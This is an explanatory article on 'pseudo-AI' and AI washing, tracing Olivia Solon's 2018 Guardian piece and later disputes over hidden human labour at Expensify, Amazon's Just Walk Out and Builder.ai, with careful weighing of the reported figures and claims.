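# "Pseudo-AI" after Olivia Solon: hidden human labour and AI-washing disputes, 2018 to 2026

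## The 2018 "pseudo-AI" article and who took up the term

Pseudo-AI is a product that a company presents as automated when people secretly do some or all of the work. The journalist Olivia Solon made the term widely known with "The rise of 'pseudo-AI'", a Guardian article of 6 July 2018 about technology firms that used people to do work attributed to bots. Similar questions have since come up about Amazon's Just Walk Out shops and the start-up Builder.ai, and regulators and prosecutors have brought cases over inflated claims about AI. Not all of these disputes involve hidden workers, and a resemblance to what Solon described is not evidence that anyone involved had read her article.

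Solon did not coin the word. Her source Gregory Koberger, chief executive of the software company ReadMe, told her he had come across a lot of "pseudo-AIs", according to *The Rise of 'Pseudo-AI'*, a short Social Science Research Council entry on her article.

### What Solon reported

Much of the article collected cases that other journalists had uncovered separately. Axios's *What we're reading* summarised four of them in the same month. The Wall Street Journal had found that apps promising to search a user's inbox for discounts and travel bookings sometimes showed private emails to employees. Recode had reported in 2015 that Facebook's assistant M passed the requests it could not handle to people. Bloomberg had profiled overworked staff who impersonated chatbots and personal assistants. The expenses company Expensify had paid strangers to read its customers' receipts.

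*Sometimes the 'Bots Turn Out To Be Humans* (Mind Matters, 2018) quotes Solon's account of Edison Software, where engineers read the emails of hundreds of users, with identities redacted, to improve a feature that suggested replies. Users had little way of knowing this, because the company's privacy policy did not mention that people would read their messages.

Expensify is the best documented of the four. Its customers photograph a receipt, and its SmartScan feature picks out the merchant, date and price. The company widely advertised this as automated, according to *Expensify CEO says its 'automated' service is 'proud' to use humans* (Business Insider, 2017). In November 2017 Rochelle LaPlante, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, found Expensify receipts among the jobs on that marketplace, where people do small online tasks, usually for a few cents each. LaPlante showed Quartz an Uber receipt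 with the passenger's name and both addresses, and an invoice from a hotel in Riyadh with the guest's bank account number and spending at the bar. Workers had to type in what the customer had paid. They were paid 10 to 12 cents for a set of six receipts, according to *Software company Expensify admits to outsourcing work containing sensitive data* (ConsumerAffairs).

People had been reading Expensify's receipts since the company started. David Barrett, its founder and chief executive, said that it had used Mechanical Turk from 2009 and replaced those workers in 2012 with a private workforce, which read the images that the software could not. LaPlante saw a new test on Mechanical Turk, which ran from 15 to 23 November and included about 10% of the receipts from non-paying customers. The company told Business Insider that any Mechanical Turk worker could open these receipts for 24 hours of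 the test, and that only its own private workers could open them for the rest.

Expensify gave conflicting figures for how many customers this affected. It told Business Insider that the figure was about 1 in 25,000, but Barrett's blog post, as Quartz quoted it, put it at "less than 0.00004% of users", which is a hundred times smaller. Based on the 4.5 million users that Quartz reported, the first figure is about 180 people. The second is fewer than two, which seems too few to explain the variety of receipts LaPlante found. Someone probably wrote down the fraction 0.00004 and added a per cent sign.

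Barrett denied that there was anything to expose. He argued that "automated" meant customers did not have to enter the information themselves, and that how the company managed this was "a technical detail". He also said the human helpers were never a secret, and Expensify had indeed acknowledged them before. That acknowledgement somewhat weakens the charge of secrecy and makes Expensify a less clear-cut case of pseudo-AI than its place in the article suggests. Barrett's defence of the advertising is weaker, because customers may well care whether software or a stranger reads the hotel bills they photograph.

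Koberger said that using people first lets a start-up skip many technical and business problems early on and still build something; he called it prototyping the AI with human beings. A CBC News article quoted by Mind Matters pointed out that working by hand first can also show whether the product solves a problem that customers care about. It can supply data as well. Most machine learning in commercial use at the time was supervised, which means that an algorithm learns from examples people have already labelled, and a firm with no examples can get them by having staff do the task and keeping their answers. Money is also a factor, because good training data is expensive. Quartz noted that venture capitalists are much less eager to fund technology that runs partly on people, since people cost more than an algorithm and are harder to scale. A company could build prototypes, test demand and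 gather data with its customers' full knowledge, but the investors' preference gives it a reason to keep quiet about the staff.

### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) argued that pseudo-AI will not fade as the software improves, as it should if it were only prototyping. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville studied micro-work (small paid online tasks) in France in 2017 and 2018, using 908 questionnaires from workers on the platform Foule Factory and interviews with workers, clients and platform owners. They sorted the workers' tasks into three roles.

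A trainer prepares the data a system learns from. Many of the Foule Factory workers had recorded themselves reading short French sentences so that voice assistants could learn French accents.

A verifier checks a finished system's output. One interviewee, J., spent six months listening to clips of people talking to a virtual assistant, most between 3 and 15 seconds long, and correcting the assistant's transcriptions. The assistant's users did not know about her, but she was not standing in for the software, which was already running and had tried to transcribe every clip itself.

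An imitator does the task in the machine's place. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up that sold an email assistant for scheduling meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months before they wrote the program. According to a student who had interned there, a luxury travel company advertised recommendations drawn automatically from customers' social media, but sent all the work to contractors in Madagascar and used no machine learning.

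In pseudo-AI, people imitate an AI without the customer's knowledge. Solon had made much the same distinction in the passage that e-flux reproduced, where she contrasted workers at a company called Scale, who label cars and pedestrians in camera images to train an AI to recognise them, with firms that "fake it until they make it" with users and investors.

In practice the roles overlap, as Tubaro and colleagues accepted, especially where a person corrects mistakes while the customer waits. Julie Desk said that its program, once built, got 80% of the work right and operators corrected the other 20%, but an operator also approved every reply before it went out. Its automation rate, the share of tasks that a system completes without a person stepping in, was therefore zero. A company can honestly quote either the 80% or the zero, but the two figures give a buyer very different pictures of the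 product.

The argument that the work is permanent is strongest for verifiers, since someone has to check outputs for as long as a system is in use. For imitators, the argument depends on price, because a firm has a reason to use a person where that is cheaper than the software. Tubaro and colleagues limited their claim to an industry built on statistical learning and still attracting investment. Six years later, Rani and Williams (2026), two researchers at the International Labour Organization, still described AI as dependent on vast amounts of human labour throughout its life in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*.

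### AI washing and fauxtomation

AI washing, a term that often turns up in the same discussions, means overstating how far a product or company uses AI, whether or not there are hidden workers. The research firm Gartner (2017) was using it a year before Solon's article, by analogy with greenwashing, the exaggeration of a product's environmental merits. Accounts that date the term to 2019 are therefore at least two years late. In 2017, more than 1,000 vendors said they sold AI, and Gartner thought many were applying the label "a little too indiscriminately". Recent academic usage has stayed close to Gartner's. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) describes a symbolic adoption of AI that takes the place of real innovation.

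AI washing does not always involve the hidden human labour that defines pseudo-AI. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tests whether an AI label on a pointing device acts as a placebo, and finds that it raises users' expectations but does not improve their interaction with the device. A mouse with a false AI label deceives its buyer, but no person is secretly doing its work. The same distinction matters for a statistic that newspapers reported in 2019. The investment firm MMC Ventures had reviewed some 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI that matched their sales pitch in about 60% of them. The remaining 40% may have been AI washing, but the figure does not show how many secretly had people doing the work, and some may simply have run ordinary software.

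An inflated claim made to investors can be a material misstatement, meaning a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. Most of the later enforcement cases depend on a test of this kind, which a company can fail with or without hidden workers. By 2026 people also used "AI washing" to mean blaming AI for layoffs that had little to do with it.

The writer Astra Taylor uses "fauxtomation" for supposed automation that hides or shifts human labour. In *The Automation Charade* (2018), she wrote that people who mistake it for real automation come to believe "that machines are smarter than they really are" and fail to value the work of others. She is more concerned with the worker than the customer, and her term is broader than Solon's. Working Library's *Fauxtomation* gives the example of software that finds dogs and cats in photographs. The software does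 sort the pictures, so it is not pseudo-AI, but thousands of badly paid people had to label images first.

Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025), in *Pseudo-Automation*, interviewed 22 current and former cashiers and described self-checkout machines as devices that shift the cashier's task to an unpaid customer. Customers scan the groceries themselves, so they almost certainly know they are doing the work. Unlike pseudo-AI, pseudo-automation in their sense therefore does not depend on deception about who does the work.

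### Who took up the term

The earliest responses came within weeks and raised different concerns. Axios focused on investors. Some experts already feared an "AI winter", when disappointed expectations drive money out of the field, and Axios suggested that the discovery that AI was "just underpaid people" might set one off. In August 2018 Mind Matters paired Solon's examples with a comment from Alison Darcy, the inventor of the therapy chatbot Woebot, who called the practice the "Wizard of Oz technique" and said the lack of transparency did not help a public already afraid of AI. No AI winter followed. A few years later, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*, products such as ChatGPT started a boom that gave companies new chances to pass off human work as a machine's.

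The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) published a legal analysis that named Solon's article and asked what pseudo-AI meant for a company that buys such a service, perhaps without knowing it. If a privacy policy suggests that only machines will handle customers' data, but people read the data, the US Federal Trade Commission may enforce the policy as written. If the data are medical, penalties under the health privacy law HIPAA may follow. According to the analysis, these are likely if the buyer did not know that people were involved and so had no safeguards in place. Financial records raise a similar problem under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. European data protection law mostly treats manual and automated processing alike, so the legal risk there comes from poor security or a broken promise.

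The analysis therefore advised buyers to have their own experts examine the product, to get indemnities for privacy violations and, above all, to ask for a warranty that the vendor is "actually using AI as described, rather than human workers". It also cited research from Osaka University which found that people disclose more to an AI than to a person. This makes the deception worse than mislabelling a product, because customers may have revealed things they would not have told a person.

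However, the IAPP used the term more loosely than Solon had. It counted as pseudo-AI any human work that an AI would eventually take over, and it approved of some uses, such as a closed beta test in which a small group of early users know that people are doing the work and so are not deceived.

Gemma Newlands, a researcher on AI and work, narrowed the definition further. The abstract of Newlands (2019), *Pseudo-AI: The Workplace Implications of Ontological Obfuscation*, a conference paper given in New Orleans, limits the term to workers who carry out tasks that a company describes as automatic, or who talk to users while pretending to be the AI. Newlands objected to the comparison with "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a researcher simulates a machine, arguing that applying the phrase to a business overlooks the ethics of the arrangement and the workers who get no recognition. Newlands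 also asked how such workers resist, for instance by revealing to a user that they are human. The abstract describes the phenomenon as "referred to as 'pseudo-AI'" but does not name Solon, so it is evidence that the term had spread but does not show where Newlands found it.

The vocabulary had changed by the time of Newlands's *Lifting the curtain* (2021). Its abstract uses "impersonation", the term that Tubaro and colleagues had used a year earlier, and mentions neither Solon nor pseudo-AI. The article argues that companies renting out AI services online show or hide human labour as it suits them. Paid workers who prepare data, check results or impersonate the system stay out of sight. When the client's own staff have to help train the service, the vendor has to admit how much the software cannot do. BI Norwegian Business School, in *How artificial is artificial intelligence, really?*, summarised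 the motives as easier funding and fewer awkward questions.

Their own paper does not cite Solon either, although the imitator is the closest academic counterpart to what she described and they drew on press reports from the Guardian, the Financial Times and the New York Times. Moradi and colleagues do not cite her, and "Solon" appears in their references only as the first name of the scholar Solon Barocas. Outside these studies, a research page from 2025 still lists the article in its references, under the title *FAUXTOMATION*.

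## Amazon's Just Walk Out and the 2024 dispute over human reviewers

Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without a checkout, is a harder case than the start-ups Solon wrote about because the software worked at least some of the time and Amazon admitted that people reviewed some of its output. The 2024 dispute was about how much they reviewed and whether customers' bills depended on the reviewers.

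### How a shop works

Amazon opened its first Amazon Go convenience store to the public in Seattle in January 2018 and brought Just Walk Out to its larger Amazon Fresh grocery shops in 2020. Customers usually identify themselves at an entry gate with a bank card, a phone or, in some hospitals, a staff badge. The system links the payment method to a temporary numeric code that represents the shopper until they leave.

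Cameras on the ceiling cover the whole shop, and weight sensors in the shelves help detect small items that a hand can hide. According to Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?*, the software also uses a three-dimensional map of the shop and a catalogue of its products. When a shopper touches a product, the software infers who took what, adds the item to that shopper's virtual cart, and removes it if the shopper puts it back. Customers scan nothing and see no running total, so they can't check what the software inferred until the receipt arrives, some time after they have left.

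Dilip Kumar, the system's co-inventor, explained in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024) that the software attaches a level of confidence to each inference. If the confidence is too low, a person may check the video before the receipt goes out. Staff also check a small sample of other visits before then, because the system "can't audit itself". Separately, they label recordings to train the algorithms. This labelling can happen long after the sale and does not affect the bill.

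### Where the figures came from

In *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*, published in May 2023 by the technology business website The Information, Theo Wayt reported that Amazon's team in India numbered over 1,000 in mid-2022 and that its work included labelling videos and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the headcount but acknowledged the labelling and checking. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an anonymous source who had worked on the technology said the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, at least 14 times Amazon's target of 20 to 50.

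The old figures got little attention until 2 April 2024, when The Information reported that Amazon would remove the system from most of its Fresh shops. They then went viral. A Gizmodo article, which Quartz also carried, said the cashiers "were simply moved off-site, and they watched you as you shopped". But it later blamed late receipts on offshore cashiers "rewatching videos", which means they were watching recordings. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) was more careful, describing workers who labelled training data and reviewed problem transactions as a backup.

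The ratio also changed when BBC's *What is 'AI washing' and why is it a problem?* reported 700 reviews per 1,000 sales as "almost three quarters of the transactions", which is a different quantity. According to KUOW's *Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI*, Wayt's count of reviews could include a shopper picking an item up and setting it back down. If one visit could produce several reviews, the 700 may have come from far fewer than 700 visits.

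Amazon attributed withdrawing Just Walk Out from its Fresh shops to cost and customer preference, though many readers took it as proof that the technology had been a sham. Kumar said that the cost of Just Walk Out rises with the floor area it has to cover, while the cost of its replacement, a scanner-equipped trolley called the Dash Cart, rises with the number of shoppers. He added that people on a big weekly shop want to see what they are spending. Will Glaser, chief executive of the rival company Grabango, told PYMNTS, in *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Pivot*, that the system was "prohibitively expensive to install and operate". These costs could explain the withdrawal even if no one had reviewed any purchases, though paying reviewers must have added to them.

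### Amazon's reply

Amazon gave its fullest reply in a blog post by Kumar on 17 April. It called the reports "erroneous" and denied that the technology relied on "human reviewers watching from afar". Amazon said its staff labelled real and synthetic shopping data to improve the models, but did not watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts, which the algorithms did automatically. Kumar added that human reviewers were common in any AI system where accuracy was a high priority.

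An Amazon spokesperson told PYMNTS that staff validated "a small portion of shopping visits" from recorded clips. Another, Nathan Strauss, said this happened in "a small minority" of visits, when the technology failed to determine what a shopper had taken, as Entrepreneur reported. Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge of the product, said in Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) that the team in India was "way less than 1,000" people, who watched some videos after the fact and in a small percentage of cases helped make sure receipts were accurate. Jenkins had also told the research firm Forrester that claims of heavy human intervention had "no factual basis", according to *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out*, and that small shops with near-identical layouts needed little or none. Kumar told GeekWire that human involvement had fallen as accuracy improved,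 and that only this allowed Amazon to open so many shops at once.

When Del Rey asked about the figure of 700, Kumar said it "sounds high" but gave no other number. Kumar acknowledged that Amazon had tagged a significant portion of the early transactions in its large shops, but said it did this to train the algorithms and not while receipts were being generated. Amazon would not disclose the share of receipts that people reviewed.

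The denial of live viewing is believable, and nothing in Wayt's reporting contradicts it. But it does not settle much, because someone who checks a recording ten minutes after the customer has left, and before the bill goes out, can affect the bill as much as someone watching live. Kumar did not specifically mention such checks in the post, although Kumar and Jenkins both described them in interviews published the same day. Both headcounts may be right, since Wayt's was for mid-2022 and Jenkins was speaking almost two years later.

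The evidence against Amazon's "small portion" claim comes mainly from a recently laid-off senior member of the team. This person said in Gizmodo's *Amazon Kills 'Just Walk Out' Development, Source Says* that people had reviewed almost all purchases at the launch and still reviewed 20% to 50% in April 2024. The team in India verified videos that the system had flagged as "low-confidence events". Amazon confirmed the verification but disputed the share. The figures come from one anonymous source who may have a grievance, but the source's account agrees with Kumar's that the share had fallen.

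Late receipts also suggest human review. Customers often waited hours for them, and KUOW attributed the delay to reviewers double-checking the footage. But slow computing may have contributed, since Amazon said in its post that it was working on faster processing to speed up receipts.

### What 700 reviews in 1,000 purchases could mean

The table shows three hypothetical ways staff could review 700 of a shop's 1,000 sales, once each. The error counts are invented.

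| What the staff do | Baskets the software got wrong, of the 700 | Bills that waited for a person | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the video after the bill has gone out | 14 | 0 | 100% |
| Check the basket before the bill goes out | 14 | 700 | 30% |
| Check the basket before the bill goes out, with weaker software | 350 | 700 | 30% |

The software is equally accurate in the first two rows, but no customer's bill depends on a reviewer in the first, while 700 bills do in the second. In the last two rows, the same number of bills depend on reviewers, but the weaker software makes 25 times as many mistakes. The review rate is 70% in every row, so it doesn't reflect these differences. It also doesn't cover the other 300 sales, where any mistakes reach the customer unreviewed.

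Kumar's account of the early large shops mostly resembles the first row and partly the second. The former employee's account resembles the second or third. Only Amazon's internal records of when each review took place and how often the reviewer changed the basket could show which account is right.

Basket size also affects the review rate. The head of a competing company told Gizmodo that people buy at most five or six items in a small convenience store but can pick up over 100 in a supermarket. If software flagged 2% of items as doubtful, independently of one another, and any flagged item sent the whole visit to a reviewer, about 10% of five-item visits and 70% of 60-item visits would be reviewed. A grocery shop can therefore have a high review rate even if its software rarely flags any single item.

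A falling review rate is also ambiguous, because Amazon could reduce reviews by improving the software or by lowering the confidence threshold below which a person checks a purchase, which would let more mistakes through.

### Verifiers or imitators

In Tubaro and colleagues' terms, the staff who labelled old recordings were trainers, and those who checked a sample of baskets were verifiers. Reviewers of low-confidence purchases are harder to classify. A reviewer who confirmed the software's best guess was still a verifier. But if, as Strauss put it, the software could not tell what the shopper had taken, the reviewer who decided was doing the software's job for that purchase and was therefore an imitator.

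Even on Amazon's own account, therefore, people probably stood in for the software sometimes, but only where it failed. This is very different from moving cashiers off-site. It also differs from Presto's drive-through software, which a retail consultant mentioned to PYMNTS as a similar disappointment. Presto's offshore staff placed orders while the customer waited. If Gizmodo's source is right about the launch, the early shops were much closer to pseudo-AI than those of 2024, although the people reviewing nearly every purchase may still have mostly confirmed what the software had found.

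Pseudo-AI also requires that the human work be hidden, and Amazon hid it only partly. Before the first Go store opened to the public, Del Rey had reported that people worked behind the scenes, and Amazon acknowledged the checks in 2023. A few months later, according to The Information, an Amazon executive compared the technology to "magic" in a press release. A shopper who knew only the advertising would have had little reason to suspect that a person might look at the video.

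### How commentators framed the case

The BBC used the affair to introduce the term "AI washing", calling the case a high-profile example of a growing question about inflated claims, "whatever the exact details". The article sensibly did not try to settle those details, so it is not evidence that Amazon overstated anything. Raconteur also used the term, but described it as businesses boasting of machine learning while people do the real work, which is nearly the definition of pseudo-AI.

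Scientific American preferred the term "fauxtomation". Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the magazine that the practice hides human work and inflates the value of the supposed automation. The term fits Just Walk Out fairly well because it applies as much to people who train an AI system or check its output as to people who imitate one, and it does not depend on the disputed 70% figure. The magazine also compared the system to X.ai, a scheduling assistant whose human trainers had reviewed almost all incoming emails.

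The sociologist Janet Vertesi saw Just Walk Out as outsourcing. "Your automated cashier isn't an AI, just someone in India," Vertesi (2024) wrote in *Don't Be Fooled*, two days after the news broke. That description of the shops goes too far because it ignores the software's role. The broader argument is stronger. Vertesi and colleagues use the term "pre-automation" for companies that hire people to do tasks they have promised to automate, while attracting investment. Vertesi argues that talk of AI distracts from the movement of jobs to places where labour is cheap. Benjamin Shestakofsky, another sociologist, told KUOW that hiding such workers also makes it easier to pay them as little as possible.

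Retail Insight Network's *Just Walk Out is a dud* (2024) defended Amazon on this point, arguing that critics had misunderstood how companies build AI, because people have to label the data. This answers the complaint that Amazon employed labellers, but not the complaint that customers were unaware of reviewers who could change their bills.

Neither these articles nor the reports by Gizmodo, KUOW, Axios and PYMNTS name Solon or use the term "pseudo-AI" in their text, though other coverage may have made the connection. On this evidence, Just Walk Out resembles what Solon described, but her article did not visibly shape the debate.

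### The technology in 2026

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, but it kept the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that it was selling Just Walk Out as a service to more than 360 locations run by other companies. Amazon was also using it in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its North American warehouses, with many more planned for the year. In September VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported a new site at a college in Washington state.

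Amazon has changed the software considerably since the dispute. In July 2024 it introduced a model that analyses the data from all cameras and sensors together, where the earlier one followed each item in sequence, according to Retail IT Insights' *Amazon's Just Walk Out Technology Just Got Even More Accurate* (2024). The next model uses only cameras and matches or beats the version with weight sensors, according to Amazon's *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology*. When the view is blocked or a shopper keeps picking things up and putting them back, this model searches the video again and zooms in for more evidence. Reviewers once handled doubtful cases of this sort. Amazon describes the accuracy as "near-human-level" but does not say how many purchases a person still checks.

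## Builder.ai, from the 2019 doubts to the 2025 collapse

Builder.ai, a London start-up that sold custom apps, said openly that people would write part of the code. The dispute was at first over how much its software did, and later over whether people had ever posed as that software. The company collapsed in 2025 over a separate issue, whether its sales were real.

### The promises of Engineer.ai

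Sachin Dev Duggal founded the company in 2016 and first ran it as Engineer.ai. At an event in New Delhi in 2018, he said that ordering an app from its AI, Natasha, was as easy as ordering a pizza. "Majority of the work is done by AI," he said, and more than 26,000 engineers around the world added the "little pieces that are missing" (TNW, *This startup's 'AI' to build your apps is just a bunch of human devs*, 2019). He claimed that the AI had done 82% of the work on the event's own app in under an hour. Human engineers then spent five weeks on the rest.

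It is hard to know what the 82% measured. Even one engineer on a 40-hour week would have put 200 hours into the remaining 18%, so the figure was not a share of the time spent. It may have been a share of the features or lines of code, if the software copied most of them from earlier projects. Duggal later said the company took a little over six weeks to build a platform for Miles Davis's estate, then reused much of the code to build one for Fader Fort in five to seven days. Such reuse saves a lot of work, but ordinary software firms do it too, and it doesn't require AI.

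In August 2019, the Wall Street Journal's *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy* (Purnell and Olson) cited documents and several people familiar with Builder.ai, including current and former staff. These sources suggested that the company did not use AI to assemble code as it claimed, and that engineers in India and elsewhere did most of that work, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Startup Claims To Automate App Making But Actually Just Uses Humans* (2019). TNW's summary adds that the company had started building its AI only in the previous two months and was at least a year from using it in its core services. The Verge, also quoted by Slashdot, reported that when asked what AI it did have, the company named language processing and a "decision tree". These tools can help run a software agency, the first by estimating prices and timelines and the second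 by assigning tasks to engineers, but they don't write apps.

The Journal also revealed that Robert Holdheim, the former chief business officer, had sued in Los Angeles in February 2019, saying the company fired him after he confronted Duggal about misuse of funds. He sought $5 million, according to People Matters' *AI fraud*. The best-known line from the affair, that every start-up exaggerates to get funding, comes from this case. TNW presented it as Duggal's response to the suit, but a translated copy on vechnayamolodost.ru (2019) of the Journal's article attributes it to Holdheim's complaint. That makes it an opponent's account of a private conversation rather than a public admission.

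Duggal said the company would defend the suit vigorously. In *A Midsummer Night's Trial*, an open letter replying to the Journal, he wrote, "We've never claimed to automate software development." The company's term was "Human-Assisted AI", and he thought fully automatic programming was at least seven years away. More than 100 outside development firms supplied the people. He wrote that software set all prices and timelines, and that about 1% of customers had specified and started a project without speaking to anyone before the kick-off meeting. Three investors told the Journal they had confidence in the company, and one of them, Lakestar, said the company had been very careful in presenting its technology.

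The letter is a good answer to the claim that the company hid its developers, since Duggal had also mentioned them in New Delhi, but it does little to address the charge of exaggeration. He had said that AI did most of the work, and the letter's figures cover how projects were sold and staffed, not who wrote the code. By his own count, about 99% of customers needed to talk to someone before work began.

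### What Builder.ai sold later

The company relaunched Natasha in September 2021 as "the world's first AI-powered product manager", according to the press release in AIwire's *Introduces AI-Powered Product Manager Natasha* (2021). Natasha was meant to talk to customers and turn their ideas into specifications. Developers then adapted and joined reusable blocks of code for common features. There were more than 650 of these blocks, according to Microsoft's partner page *Builder.ai*, which compared them to Lego. In the company's 2021 pitch, Natasha promised that "my network of geeks" would build the app, so customers who read it knew that people were involved.

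Software that wrote new code came later still. The company announced Natasha CodeGen in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Gergely Orosz talked to former staff and described how it worked in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, an article in his newsletter for software engineers, The Pragmatic Engineer. The system divided a project into small tasks, each with conditions the finished code had to meet. For each task, a large language model planned the steps and wrote tests, then wrote the code and ran it against them. Only code that passed every test was proposed as a change to the project. A run took a few minutes. The team used GPT and Claude, models built by other companies, and compared new versions on its own coding benchmarks before choosing one.

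About 15 engineers worked on CodeGen, most of them in Britain and around three in India. Outsourcing firms supplied 500 to 1,000 developers in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and elsewhere to work on customers' apps. The company had more than 500 client apps in progress in 2024, so there were at most about two outside developers per app. That could mean that the blocks and the generator saved a good deal of labour, or just that many of the apps were small. Either way, the company still depended on people. Former engineers told Orosz that staff disagreed about whether the main product was the Natasha software or the bespoke development service.

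The company also used facial recognition to confirm that the right contractor was at the keyboard, and another system flagged contractors who billed for eight hours but had been active for less. Yash Mittal, a former associate product director, wrote that fraud by outside developers took nearly two years to get under control. Another 300 or so engineers on the payroll built in-house equivalents of Zoom, Slack and Jira, which the company could have bought. Orosz thought this lack of focus had probably held back revenue.

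### How the money ran out

Investors put more than $450 million into Builder.ai, including a $250 million round in 2023 led by the Qatar Investment Authority. By the summer of 2024 the board was worried about gaps between reported sales and actual revenue, according to MoneyWeek's *Sachin Dev Duggal's Builder.ai*. The company took an emergency loan that year from lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit. The lenders had seen a sales forecast of $220 million for 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025).

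On 27 February 2025 Manpreet Ratia replaced Duggal as chief executive. The company's announcement, *Builder.ai Strengthens Leadership with the Appointment of Manpreet Ratia as CEO* (2025), presented the change as preparation for growth, with Duggal staying on the board as "Chief Wizard". Bloomberg's *'Entrepreneur of the Year' Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025) later reported that he had been pushed out as investors grew suspicious. *Microsoft-Backed Startup Builder.ai Hires Auditors to Investigate Inflated Sales* (Purnell, Bergen and Sun, 2025) reported that, about a month after the change, Ratia confirmed the company had hired auditors to examine two years of accounts and had cut its revenue estimate for the second half of 2024 by about 25%.

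If sales were spread evenly over the year, that cut removed only an eighth of the annual total. The next revision removed three quarters, lowering 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million in provisional accounts, according to the Financial Times report that Orosz quoted. Bloomberg's sources said about $50 million. The same accounts reduced 2023 sales from $180 million to roughly $45 million. The 2023 revision is more damaging because the company had already reported the $180 million for a finished year, whereas the $220 million began as a forecast, which a company can miss honestly. All these numbers come from unnamed people familiar with the accounts.

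Viola then took $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts, leaving $5 million. On 20 May Ratia said the company was filing for bankruptcy but gave no clear reason for the seizure, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Bloomberg reported two days later that the revenue shortfall had been a factor in the lenders' actions. The company also owed Amazon's cloud business $88 million and Microsoft about $30 million, according to ITPro's *'The latest example of FOMO investing'*. About 1,000 people, some 80% of the staff, lost their jobs. By the end of August the company was in liquidation in a Delaware court, according to a New York Times article quoted in the forum thread *AI = dot.com?*.

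Some of the missing revenue may never have existed. Bloomberg reported at the end of May that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian social media company, had billed each other for nearly identical sums between 2021 and 2024 for services that neither provided. Billing of this kind can raise both companies' reported sales although neither gains any money. Umang Bedi, VerSe's co-founder, called the allegations "absolutely baseless", according to TechSpot. TechSpot put the invoices at "millions of dollars" and said they had inflated revenue by up to 300%. Unless the sums were much larger than that phrase suggests, they would explain only part of a gap of about $165 million in 2024 alone. In the Financial Times, *Inside the collapse of Microsoft-backed UK tech unicorn Builder.ai* (Heal and Smith, 2025) went further than the VerSe allegation, saying in its standfirst that investors might have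 backed a business that "largely reported artificial revenues".

### The 700 engineers

Around the start of June, a claim that 700 engineers in India had pretended to be Builder.ai's AI began to draw more attention than the story about the company's accounting. According to Orosz, the Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a self-proclaimed crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. Linas Beliūnas, who writes a finance newsletter, shared it with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers, and many publications repeated it. Business Today cited a widely shared post by Bernhard Engelbrecht, the founder of Ebern Finance, which may be the post the Financial Times identified.

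The claim grew as it spread. Business Today wrote that developers had fulfilled customers' requests by hand. Crooks and Liars (2025) quoted that article and wrote that the company "now admits" this, although the quoted passage contains no admission. Daily Sabah's *How Microsoft-backed Builder.ai, once valued at $1.5B, collapsed*, which credited the Times of India, described the workers as "purportedly posing as chatbots". That phrase suggests people answering a chat window in real time, whereas the developers spent weeks building an app. Business Today also wrote that the company had collapsed "after revelations" about the engineers, but Ratia had announced the bankruptcy before the story went viral.

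Orosz (2025) published a correction in *The Pulse #137* on 12 June, admitting that the newsletter had repeated the claim a week earlier. The former engineers said the code generator was real, and Orosz thought the number 700 probably came from the 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers, who worked in several countries, not just India. Orosz also argued that the alleged scheme would have been pointless, because a person takes far too long to write code while a user waits, and by 2024 anyone hired to fake an AI coder would have used a language model.

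This account of CodeGen is convincing, particularly since the former staff could describe its components in detail. It doesn't clear the company for earlier years, when language models could not yet have done the job and the Journal's sources said people did most of the coding. Orosz's sources were engineers who also feared the story would hurt their careers. They were well placed to know what they had built, but perhaps not what salespeople told customers or how much of a typical client's app the generator wrote.

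The main evidence on the other side is TechSpot's account, published at the height of the viral story. It says that engineers in Noida and Bangalore coded projects by hand and were told to make their replies read like an AI's. It quotes a former engineer in Bangalore, who said staff had to "never mention our location" and avoid Indian turns of phrase, and a 2022 memo, which said that "human labor isn't part of the story". TechSpot credited internal documents and employee accounts seen by Bloomberg but did not say which Bloomberg article it was relying on. The piece makes at least two mistakes elsewhere. It says that Microsoft invested $455 million in 2023, which is roughly what Builder.ai raised from all its investors over its lifetime, and it dates Bloomberg's VerSe report to April instead of May. The quotations may still be genuine, but they need better support.

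Even if they are genuine, not all of them describe people posing as a machine. TechSpot says that the team timed its updates to British office hours "to maintain the illusion of automation", but software can send updates at any hour. Staff who avoided Indian phrases and sent updates during the British working day sound more like people pretending to be in Britain, as some call-centre workers do. That would have deceived customers about where the developers were, but not about whether they existed. Only the alleged instruction to imitate AI responses would make the developers imitators in Tubaro and colleagues' sense, working without the customer's knowledge.

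### What is alleged and what is proved

Builder.ai was accused of overstating its automation, having people imitate a machine and reporting false revenue. Any one of these charges could be true without the others. The company's code archive could show how much of the code its software wrote, its chat logs could show who answered customers, and its invoices and bank records could show whether the sales were real.

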